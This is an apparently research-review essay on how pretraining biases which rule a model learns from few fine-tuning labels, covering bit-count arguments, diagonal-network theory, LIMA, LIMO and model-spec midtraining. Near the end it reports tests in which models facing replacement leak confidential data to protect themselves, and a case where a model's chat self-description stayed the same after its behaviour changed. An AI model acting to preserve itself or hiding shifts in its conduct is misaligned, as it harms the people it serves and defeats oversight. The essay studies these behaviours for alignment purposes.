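One correct separating label puts the intended rule barely ahead, at 19 to 16, and a second makes it the clear favourite. But if the first separating label is one of the 5% that are wrong, the rival's lead grows to 304 to 1, and it then takes two correct labels to put the intended rule ahead at 19 to 16.

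In bits, the whole calculation is an addition:

log₂(odds for the intended rule) = L(rival) − L(intended) + s × log₂((1 − e) / e)

Here e is the share of wrong labels, and s is the number of separating labels that support the intended rule minus the number that support the rival. With 5% errors, each separating label contributes about 4.25 bits, so one is just enough to close the gap of 4 bits. With 30% errors, each contributes only 1.22 bits, and closing the same gap takes four. A gap of 40 bits takes ten labels at 5% errors. So a fairly small number of separating labels can overcome even a strong preference for the rival.

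These replies may be rare, though. If they make up 1% of all replies, a random sample of 200 has only about a 60% chance of including two or more.

The number of labels needed for accuracy depends on the length of the intended rule, but which of two rules wins when both fit the labels depends on the difference between their lengths. Pretraining can therefore reduce the number of labels needed while increasing a rival rule's lead. Suppose that before pretraining "be truthful" took 500 bits and its rival, "sound confident", took 498, which gave the rival a lead of only 4 to 1. Pretraining then reduces the labels needed for 95% accuracy from 6,992 to 227 but raises the rival's lead to 16 to 1, and a held-out test would show only the first change.

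A *prominent feature* is a property of inputs that a pretrained model represents strongly and simply, so that a learner finds it early. Its address is only a few bits long. Another review of Wentworth's essay illustrates prominence with a stranger who speaks no language you know and points at two power outlets, one after the other. You would conclude that he means power outlets. The two outlets fit "places where one shouldn't put a screwdriver" just as well, but that idea comes to mind much later. The reviewer thinks prominence is a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but it would be very low on anyone's list of guesses.

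Prominence helps in this example because the speaker and the listener find the same things prominent, but a language model and a shopkeeper might find different things prominent.

The argument also differs from real training, because a neural network does not keep a list of rules with their lengths, and training produces one network rather than a set of odds. An experiment like Si and colleagues' test of GPT-3 can show which of two rules a model prefers, and one could estimate the strength of that preference by adding separating labels until the answers change. But explaining how ordinary training produces the preference requires a network simple enough to solve.

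### A network in which the preference can be calculated

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) solved the case of *diagonal linear networks* in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. These networks output a weighted sum of the input's features. Each feature has its own chain of two weights, a first-layer weight w and an output weight v, with no connections between chains. The feature's total weight β is the product of w and v, minus the product of a second such chain, which allows β to be negative.

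Training has two stages:

1. The network learns a pretraining task that uses only some of the features, until it makes no errors. Both weights in the chain of a used feature typically grow.
2. The researchers reset all the output weights to one value, γ, and carry over the sizes of the first-layer weights. They also balance the positive and negative chains, so the output is zero for every input. The network then learns the fine-tuning task, again until it makes no errors.

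At the start of fine-tuning, the first-layer weights are larger for the features that pretraining used. This is the only trace of the pretraining task, and it doesn't yet affect the network's answers. Training changes a feature's total weight at a speed proportional to the squares of the weights in its chains, so the same error changes the total weight of a used feature faster than that of an unused one.

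With fewer fine-tuning examples than features, infinitely many settings of the β's fit every label. Anguita and colleagues proved which of them training reaches: the one with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty on a weight of size z is

q_k(z) = (√k / 4) × (1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k))

Nobody adds this penalty to the training procedure. It describes what gradient descent, taken in very small steps, does anyway. For small z it is close to z²/(2√k), so a feature with a larger k is cheaper to use. Each feature d has its own k:

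k_d = (2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_d/c)²)) + γ²)²

In this formula, β_d is the total weight that feature d had at the end of pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining. λ runs from −1 to 1 and compares the sizes of the two layers' weights before pretraining. It is near −1 when the output weights are much larger than the first-layer weights, and near 1 when they are much smaller. Pretraining makes β_d large for the features it uses, which makes k_d large and the penalty for using those features small.

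The penalty plays the role that length in bits did earlier, but it follows from how the network trains, so nobody has to choose a code.

### Two features that fit equally well

The formula can settle a tie like the shop's, although this case is not in the paper. Suppose two features have identical values in all the fine-tuning data, and the labels require their weights to add up to 1. Any division of the weight between them then fits the labels perfectly. Suppose also that pretraining used the first feature, with weight 1, and never used the second.

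Training picks the division with the lowest total penalty. At that point both penalties must have the same slope, since otherwise moving a little weight from one feature to the other would lower the total. The slope of q_k at z is ½ × arcsinh(2z/√k), so the slopes are equal when β₁/√k₁ = β₂/√k₂. The weights therefore divide in proportion to √k. For λ = 0:

| Scale before pretraining, c | Reset value, γ | √k of the used feature | √k of the unused feature | Share of the used feature |
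|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 11.02 | 9.04 | 55% |
| 1 | 0 | 4.83 | 4.00 | 55% |

With small starting weights and γ = 0, the familiar feature's share is nearly 100%. A reset value of 3 largely hides the effect of pretraining, because γ² = 9 appears in both k's and is much larger than the difference between them. (The paper's derivation gives 2γ² where its stated formula has γ². Using 2γ² would make the share 53%.) Large starting weights also weaken the effect of pretraining, because pretraining then barely has to change them.

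When the features disagree on an input, with the first at 1 and the second at −1, the network with the 98% share outputs 0.96, in effect following the first feature alone. The network with the 55% share outputs only 0.10. If the second feature is the intended one, both networks get the sign wrong, although both fit every label.

A single label on that input would correct them. If the label is −1, the weights must add up to 1 and the first minus the second must be −1, so the first is 0 and the second is 1. The preference from pretraining no longer affects the weights, because this network trains until it fits every label exactly and the penalty only determines what the labels leave open. The Bayesian learner, which allows for mistakes, moved from odds of 16 to 1 against the intended rule to about even. A wrong label on the same input would change the linear network just as much as a right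 one.

### Four regimes

Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers. The first is its order, between 1 and 2. At order 1, doubling a feature's weight doubles the penalty, and training tends to put all the weight on a few features. At order 2, doubling the weight quadruples the penalty, and training tends to spread the weight out. The second number is *pretraining dependence*, between −1 and 0. At −1, doubling the weight a feature had in pretraining halves the penalty on it now. At 0, pretraining makes no difference to the penalty.

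They proved that the two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2. A network therefore can't have both order 1 and a dependence of −1, which means it can't rely fully on pretrained features and also be as selective as possible among them. They distinguished four regimes within that limit. Fine-tuning reshapes the features in "rich" regimes and mostly reweights them in "lazy" ones.

| Regime | Total penalty | One way to reach it | Did best when fine-tuning used |
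|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | sum of \|β\| | λ near −1, γ near 0 | a few new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | sum of β² divided by pretraining weight | c near 0, λ near 1 | all the pretraining features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | sum of β² | very large c or γ | neither of these, nor a subset |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | between the others | small c, intermediate λ | a small subset of the pretraining features |

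The last regime is probably the closest to what developers hope for when they fine-tune a language model. The model has learned a great deal, and they want the labels to pick out a small part of that knowledge.

In these networks, λ has no effect on which function pretraining produces, but it can affect which rule the network learns in fine-tuning. Two networks can give identical outputs after pretraining and still learn different rules from the same fine-tuning labels, because they divide the same total weights differently between their layers. Testing a base model's behaviour could not reveal this difference in how the weights are divided.

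The effect appears if the tie is changed so that the used feature is only half as strong in the fine-tuning data. Fitting the labels then takes a weight of 2 on that feature alone or a weight of 1 on the unused one. With c = 0.01, γ = 0 and λ = 0, the used feature supplies about 86% of the output according to the formula, even though it is the weaker predictor. Changing λ to −0.99 lowers its share to about 22%, because the first-layer weights stay small throughout pretraining and resetting the output weights removes most of pretraining's effect on the network. In the exact tie, changing λ makes no difference as long as γ is 0, because 1 + λ multiplies both values of √k equally.

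### Tests in larger networks

Anguita and colleagues predicted error rates with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't rigorous in general, though others have later proved many of its results. The predictions closely matched the results from diagonal networks with 5,000 features, about a tenth of which mattered in pretraining. Lowering λ increased the error when fine-tuning used all the features that mattered in pretraining, but reduced it when fine-tuning used only about a tenth of them. If the network had too little pretraining data to learn the pretraining task properly, a negative λ could help even when both tasks used the same features, because the network could still correct what it had learned badly.

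They then tested for the same effects in a ResNet, a standard deep network for images. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. A ResNet has no exact counterpart of c, λ and γ, so they multiplied by a constant all the weights, only those in the earlier layers, or only those in the final layer after pretraining. Scaling up all the weights made fine-tuning less accurate, as the theory predicts. Smaller weights in the earlier layers made it more accurate, though the order among individual settings was not always consistent. Smaller weights in the final layer helped at intermediate numbers of examples.

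Fine-tuning also compressed the ResNet's final representation into fewer dimensions, nearly all of which were already present after pretraining, as expected in the rich, pretraining-dependent regime. The benefit of smaller early layers persisted with a different training algorithm, with 60 classes for pretraining and 40 for fine-tuning, and when the new task was to recognise house numbers.

The last test used a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Anguita and colleagues pretrained it on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, where only the remainder after division counts. They then fine-tuned it on the same three moduli, three others that shared prime factors with them, and three that shared none. Starting with smaller weights in the embedding, the network's first layer, generally reduced the error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably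 harder, which fits the idea that the network reused features tied to particular primes.

All of these experiments measured accuracy on the fine-tuning task, and they support the claim that the starting scale affects how a network reuses what it has learned. None of them compared a familiar feature with an unfamiliar one that fitted the labels equally well, so the 98% figure for such a tie remains a prediction about diagonal networks only.

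Such a network also differs greatly from a chatbot. The diagonal network assigns weights to features it is given, while a language model builds its own features in many layers, and fine-tuning can build more. A weighted sum also cannot express a rule with an exception, such as "be truthful, except when a sale depends on it". And developers don't usually reset a language model's output to zero before fine-tuning, so the way it already answers may add a preference that the theorem leaves out. Anguita and colleagues note that even in diagonal networks, skipping the balancing step would add a bias towards using each feature in the same direction as in pretraining.

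The theorem's outcome is also fully determined by c, λ, γ and the data. In real networks, pretraining probably makes some rules more likely than others without determining which one the network learns, as McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies of BERT showed.

### Four ways the match can fail

A few labels can fail to select the intended rule in four ways. John Maxwell described the first two in a 2020 comment on Wentworth's essay.

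**The intended rule is absent or distorted.** Pretraining may not have produced a good enough version of the concept. Maxwell's example is a language model that has learned a subtly incorrect meaning of the word "love". In the shop, the base model's closest rule to truthfulness might be "say what most web pages say". If most pages in the pretraining data said that an expensive HDMI cable gives a sharper picture, the model would tell customers the same. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into an AI system's internal language is too long to fit in the system.

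**Both rules fit every label.** In this case the model has learned the intended concept correctly, but the labels do not distinguish it from another. Maxwell imagines a system that has good concepts of both effective altruism (doing as much good as possible) and having as many grandchildren as possible. Its examples of human values fit both concepts, and it picks the second. The shop's five replies also fit more than one rule.

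**A rival is more prominent.** The labels may contain some evidence for the intended rule, but not enough to outweigh the model's bias toward a rival. Suppose that one in fifty of the shop's replies expresses some doubt, and that "sound confident" is shorter than "be truthful" by 12 bits instead of 4. With one such reply in the training set, the rival is still ahead by more than 200 to 1. This failure is easy to confuse with a tie, and the two often occur together, because prominence matters most when the labels favor neither rule. But prominence, unlike a tie, is a property of the pretrained model, so the same fifty replies might be enough for another base model.

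**The labels have systematic errors that a rival rule fits better.** Suppose the shop's staff wrongly believe that customers can't return headphones after opening the box, and say so whenever asked. "Say what the staff believe" then fits the labels better than "be truthful" does. In an exchange with Maxwell in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, Wentworth distinguishes a koala from the physical process that produces the label "koala". A learner that models the process can better predict the labels, including the mistaken ones. He gives two examples for human values: philosophers' writings reflect how well they write and whom they want to impress, and people's choices reflect their habits and faulty reasoning.

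### What more labels of the same kind can cure

If the concept is missing, more labels can eventually supply it, but pretraining no longer reduces the number needed. In the invented numbers above, the shop again needs about 7,000 labels instead of 227. A distorted concept may be harder to repair, because labels help only on examples that reveal the distortion. Even then, the model may learn from a correction about HDMI cables to "say what most web pages say, except about HDMI cables". For a model with no good concept of truthfulness, that rule is much shorter to specify than truthfulness. Such corrections can fix one error after another without the model ever learning the intended rule.

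More labels of the same kind do nothing about a tie. The ratio for each of them is 1, in any quantity.

Labels can overcome a prominent rival rule if some of them are on separating examples, where the two rules give different answers. With the 12-bit gap, three such labels put the intended rule slightly ahead, and four put it ahead by about 32 to 1. If one in fifty replies is a separating example, the shop would need about 200 replies on average to get four. If none are, both rules fit the labels equally well, and the rival wins because pretraining favors it.

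Systematic errors get worse with more data. Let "be truthful" take 12 bits and "say what the staff believe" 40, so that the intended rule starts ahead by 28 bits. Suppose 2% of the replies contain the mistake about headphones and, as before, the learner expects 5% of labels to be wrong at random. Each mistaken reply is then worth 4.25 bits to the rival:

| Replies | Replies with the mistake | Which rule leads |
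|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | "Be truthful", by about 20 bits |
| 350 | 7 | "Say what the staff believe", by about 2 bits |
| 1,000 | 20 | "Say what the staff believe", by about 57 bits |

Random labelling errors wouldn't favour the rival rule, because no short rule predicts them. If the held-out test labels contained the same systematic mistake as the training labels, the rival would even outscore the intended rule, by 100% to 98%.

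Of these failures, only a missing concept can be expected to go away with enough ordinary labels, and that takes nearly as many labels as learning the concept without pretraining. Fixing a tie, and usually a prominent rival too, depends on which cases are labeled, so Maxwell suggested having the system look for cases where the candidate rules differ and ask people about those.

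## Where a few examples have been enough

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models to behave in a new way with a thousand examples, a few examples or even one. There is strong evidence that a few examples are enough for good scores on similar inputs. Few studies test whether they are also enough to determine which rule the model follows elsewhere, which requires inputs where the rules that fit the examples lead to different behavior.

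### A thousand examples

In the best-known case, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

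The researchers wanted to test what they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which formats, among those it already knows, to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

On 300 new prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. More varied prompts and better answers improved the results in tests with a smaller base model, but up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not.

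Zhou and colleagues also ran some small tests on unfamiliar inputs. LIMA failed on 4 of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set, compared with 6 of 50 ordinary ones. The training set had no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when tested on them. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and repeated the fine-tuning, it failed on 1 of 46. These tests show that the assistant style carries over to new tasks, such as writing a stand-up routine, but they don't include cases where two possible rules would call for different responses.

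The safety test comes closer to doing so. In 13 of the 1,000 examples, the answer partly or fully refuses a harmful or offensive request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to help when that intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested a drug and explained how to give it. The 13 refusals probably fit "refuse requests that sound harmful" about as well as "refuse requests that would do harm". LIMA's mistakes suggest it learned something closer to the first rule, though ten prompts are too few to be sure.

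### Three examples in a prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined what fine-tuning changes. It took answers from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked, at each position, which tokens the base model ranked highest after the same preceding text. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Most of the large differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", which set the tone or begin a refusal.

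But a few tokens can decide what an answer says. "Yes, it will" and "Nobody can tell yet", two answers to the shop's parcel question, differ from the first word onward. After "Yes", a truthful model and a confident one might well continue in the same way.

The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour from base models without any training. Their prompt, about 1,000 tokens long, described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gave three sample questions with carefully styled answers. One sample question asked how to torture a friend who had stolen money, and the answer declined and offered better advice. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

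| Base model | No examples | Description and three examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The smaller Llama 2's safety score rose from 1.57 without examples to 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight, though its other scores were slightly lower with eight than with three. Ordinary examples, without the description or the special style, raised its average score only to 3.18. The success is therefore partly due to a written statement of the intended rule, which labels alone do not contain. Lin and colleagues also found that the models remained weak at coding and mathematics.

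### What a thousand examples did not teach

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy grew roughly as a power of the number of examples and was still rising at 1,000.

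They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. On questions that need several steps, it preferred the more accurate copy. Mostly wrong answers can therefore get a high preference score, so LIMA's own scores are much better evidence about style than about ability.

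### How much information fine-tuning adds

Part of this dispute is about words, since "knowledge" and "format" have no exact meaning in the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest length, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit.

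A 4,358-bit (545-byte) program was enough for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to score 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models in the study scored more than 29.6% without help. The last few points required far larger programs. SmolLM3, a smaller model, reached its best score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis are both right, because supporters had mostly shown that a good score requires little information, while critics had shown that the best score requires much more.

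The same measurements separate the effects of pretraining and later training. No program got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1% on GSM8K when its weights were randomly initialised. After pretraining, the model could reach 67.6%, but that took about 5 million bits. After fine-tuning and the other later stages, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Those later stages included GSM8K's own training problems, which may explain part of the drop in bits.

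*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that successes with a few examples don't establish how much of alignment is superficial. It tests what a model gains when only its output layer changes, and by that test reasoning is not superficial. But changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. It needs longer programs than other methods and scores lower, so its failure on reasoning doesn't show that the base model lacked the ability.

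A short program is also no evidence that the *intended* rule is short, because a program that produces a rival rule can score just as well. For the shop, the measure would give the length of the shortest program that scores well, and that program might produce the rule "sound confident".

An even smaller change can be enough when the training signal is a reward. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. Rewards for correct final answers raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it only to 83%, and reaching the reward-trained score with written solutions took changes 100 to 1,000 times larger. According to the researchers, this is because a written solution contains many incidental details that the model also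 has to fit, while a reward carries at most one bit per answer. However, the training used far more than a few labels, since it went through all 7,500 GSM8K problems three times. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining.

### Small sets for reasoning

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea behind LIMA to competition mathematics. From tens of millions of problems, they selected 817 hard ones, chose a detailed worked solution for each, and fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct on them. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. Fine-tuning the same model on 114,000 less carefully chosen examples raised the score to 50.2%, and another set of 100,000 lowered it to 6.5%. The model trained on the 817 problems also improved on science questions and on exams in Chinese, although its training set contained only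 mathematics and no Chinese.

These 817 examples did far less for Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size whose pretraining data had weaker mathematical content, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME. That fits the idea that the examples mostly brought out what the model had learned in pretraining. The small number of labels also somewhat understates the work behind them, since powerful reasoning models filtered the problems and wrote many of the solutions. Careful selection may matter less for stronger models. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the advantage of LIMO's data over a lower-quality set shrank as the models became more capable.

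Reinforcement learning can use even fewer problems. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), 1,389 problems selected from a set of 8,523 worked at least as well as the full set. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single problem. They repeatedly rewarded a small Qwen model for answering it correctly, and the model's score on a separate test, MATH500, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result.

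A single answer cannot have taught the model much mathematics. Another problem that worked well, about the pressure of wind on a sail, had a slightly wrong answer (12.8, where 12.7 is closer), and the model could already reliably do every step except the final cube root. Training that encouraged more varied output without rewarding correct answers still raised the score by 27.4 points. With some problems, most of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers. Wang and colleagues had ranked the problems after a training run on all 1,209, but nearly every problem they tried alone raised the score by about 30 points or more.

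Two papers from 2026 report similar results. *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports that training on one mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* reports that a small model learned the form from a few demonstrations of form alone, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

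All these tests have definite right answers, and a model can score highly without having learned how to behave when something goes wrong. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested one way things can go wrong in 15 models, including LIMO. They interrupted a model's reasoning on a problem it could solve, inserted part of its reasoning about a different problem, and checked whether it still solved the original one. The goals "solve the problem in the question" and "continue the current line of thought" normally lead to the same answer, but here they conflict.

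LIMO averaged 67.3% on ordinary mathematics tests but recovered from the interruption only 29.3% of the time, even on problems that all 15 models reliably solved. A Qwen3 model about a twentieth of its size averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. Low recovery may have causes other than a small training set, since AM-Thinking recovered only 33.4% of the time even though its developers used 2.84 million examples as well as reinforcement learning.

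To isolate the effect of the number of examples, Li and Goyal trained copies of one base model on 600 to 8,800 examples. With small sets, how often the model recovered from an interruption varied widely between checkpoints with similar test scores, though it wasn't always lower than with large sets. With large sets, checkpoints with equal scores behaved much more alike. So several hundred examples were enough to determine the test score, but not what the model did after an interruption.

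In another experiment, reinforcement learning greatly improved recovery in models that had stopped improving from training on demonstrations. Li and Goyal suggest that the demonstrations showed only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also let the models make mistakes and rewarded them for recovering. If so, reinforcement learning produced its own separating examples.

### More unlabelled data after pretraining

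Two comparisons on images tested whether unlabelled data from the task still help once a model is pretrained. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, compared classical semi-supervised methods with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. They tuned CLIP on the labelled images only. The table gives the best accuracy for each approach.

| Images | Labels | Semi-supervised | Tuned CLIP |
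|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 55.7% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 77.4% | 70.1% |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| ImageNet | 10% of the images; 2% for CLIP | 71.5% | 74.0% |

The unlabelled images helped most on the CIFAR sets, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. CLIP does badly on such small images. Its accuracy on STL-10 without any labels fell from 97.4% to 49.3% when the researchers shrank the images from 96 pixels wide to 16. Unlabelled data seem to help most where the pretrained model doesn't already represent the groups well.

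The unlabelled pictures also have to come from the right source. A method called FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and unlabelled pictures of the same ten classes. It reached 78.9%, slightly less than CLIP without labels, when it had 1,000 labels but the unlabelled pictures came from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The two experiments may differ in other details, but we would expect a drop like this under the cluster assumption.

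Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, made the comparison fairer by applying semi-supervised methods to pretrained models. They chose six datasets that are hard for such models, including scans of diseased retinas, and used between 1 and 80 labels per class. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone often matched four semi-supervised methods that also used thousands of unlabelled images.

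Another way of using those images did help on most tasks. The researchers fine-tuned several models, combined their predictions for the unlabelled images, and trained a final model on the predictions as if they were labels. This averages out the models' individual mistakes, but shared mistakes become part of the training data. If every copy of the shop's model followed "please the customer", training on their combined answer to the warranty question would reinforce that rule. Neither study tested for this problem, because the test images came from the same datasets as the labelled ones.

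### Unlabelled examples in the prompt

A Transformer can also use unlabelled examples without any change to its weights. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained Transformers on prompts that contained a few labelled points and many unlabelled ones, with the task of predicting the missing labels. They designed a network that does this in two stages:

1. The early layers compute how similar each pair of points is, as exp(−distance² / 2h), where h sets how quickly similarity fades. From these similarities they derive new coordinates, in which points lie close together if a chain of near neighbours connects them.
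2. The later layers fit the labels in the new coordinates, using steps that amount to gradient descent.

If the points lie on a rolled-up sheet, for example, the new coordinates separate points on neighbouring turns of the roll. A model can then learn much more from a few labels, as long as the labels vary smoothly along the sheet, as they did in these experiments.

With few labels, the network was more accurate than the alternatives on rolled sheets, cones, spheres and images. It also worked on shapes that were not in its training data, so it had learned a way of finding groups that carries over to new data. These results don't show which of two rules it would follow if both fitted the labels. Depth seems to matter for using the unlabelled points. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that several layers of linear attention, a simplified form of the Transformer's main operation, can benefit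 from these points but a single layer cannot.

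## The same demonstrations after different pretraining

LIMO's 817 problems helped a recent Qwen model far more than an older one. Differences in pretraining probably explain this, but the two models differ in other ways too. A more controlled experiment varies one part of the earlier training across copies of a model, then trains every copy on the same demonstrations. If the copies disagree on inputs where the demonstrations don't determine the answer, the difference in earlier training is the likely reason.

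### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Some AI companies write down how their models should behave in a long document called a *model spec* or constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, midtrained models on synthetic documents about a spec and the reasons behind it. Their simplest experiment had four steps:

1. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explains the preferences by a liking for affordable things, the other by a liking for American things.
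2. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec.
3. They fine-tuned both copies on the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences.
4. They asked both copies about subjects that the transcripts don't cover.

The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. As a control, the researchers trained copies on the documents and general chat data, but not on the cheese transcripts. These copies showed the two values more weakly.

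The earlier odds calculation predicts both results. "Prefer affordable things" and "prefer American things" fit the cheese transcripts equally well, so the odds between them depend only on the documents. The documents alone don't rule out a third rule, "have no particular preferences", but the transcripts are evidence against it.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and a stricter measure. Documents that praise American things might make a model more pro-American whether or not it ever sees a cheese transcript. To separate this effect from the one that matters here, they calculated

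interaction = (documents and cheese) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term measures how strongly a model expresses the value. If the documents alone added 10 points and the cheese transcripts alone added 5, two independent effects would add 15 together, and the interaction would be zero. They found these values, in percentage points:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
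| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, Gemma's +4.3 is just above it, and the other five could be due to chance. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so part of the variation may be noise. Even so, documents of this kind don't reliably determine how a small model extends its cheese preferences.

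### A test with higher stakes

The same method had a much larger effect on *agentic misalignment*, where a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, very different from the long email task.

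The experiment used two Qwen models that could already chat. The baseline was fine-tuning on demonstrations that include written reasoning about the spec. The table gives the share of tests in which each model acted harmfully.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

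Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to matching the combination. Baines and colleagues tested the released models trained on both and measured 3.3% and 10.7%, so this result is better supported than the cheese result.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without written reasoning, or 10 times fewer with it. We would expect such a reduction if the documents gave the intended rule a shorter description in the model's terms. Using the documents doesn't reduce the total amount of text, because someone has to generate them.

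At the largest amounts of data, Qwen3 did almost as well with reasoning demonstrations alone as with the documents added, so the demonstrations must have contained some evidence against the rival rules. But both versions took almost no harmful actions, too few for the test to detect a difference, and each point came from a single training run.

The content of the documents matters too. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added many detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm in 20% of cases when trained on the rules alone, 12% when trained with the subrules, and 2% when trained with the reasons. Reasons may have helped more because they cover cases that no list of rules mentions.

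### How many contrary labels undo the effect

Baines and colleagues tested how easily labels can override such a preference. In their invented setting, an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter whose rules never mention cost. They midtrained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one policy or the other. Then they fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 demonstrations in which both policies lead to the same choice of crew.

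When the policies disagreed, the copy with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones where the policies disagree and the clerk follows the opposite policy to the one in the documents. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

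By the earlier calculation, 164 separating labels at 4.25 bits each would overcome a lead of nearly 700 bits. A learner that followed the formula would have switched completely, but the profit copy switched only about halfway. If the developers intend the charter, these 164 labels are also systematic errors that fit a rival rule better, and errors like these may well make up 2% of real fine-tuning sets.

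Conversation didn't reveal the change. In ordinary chats, the charter copy continued to describe and endorse the charter about as often as before.

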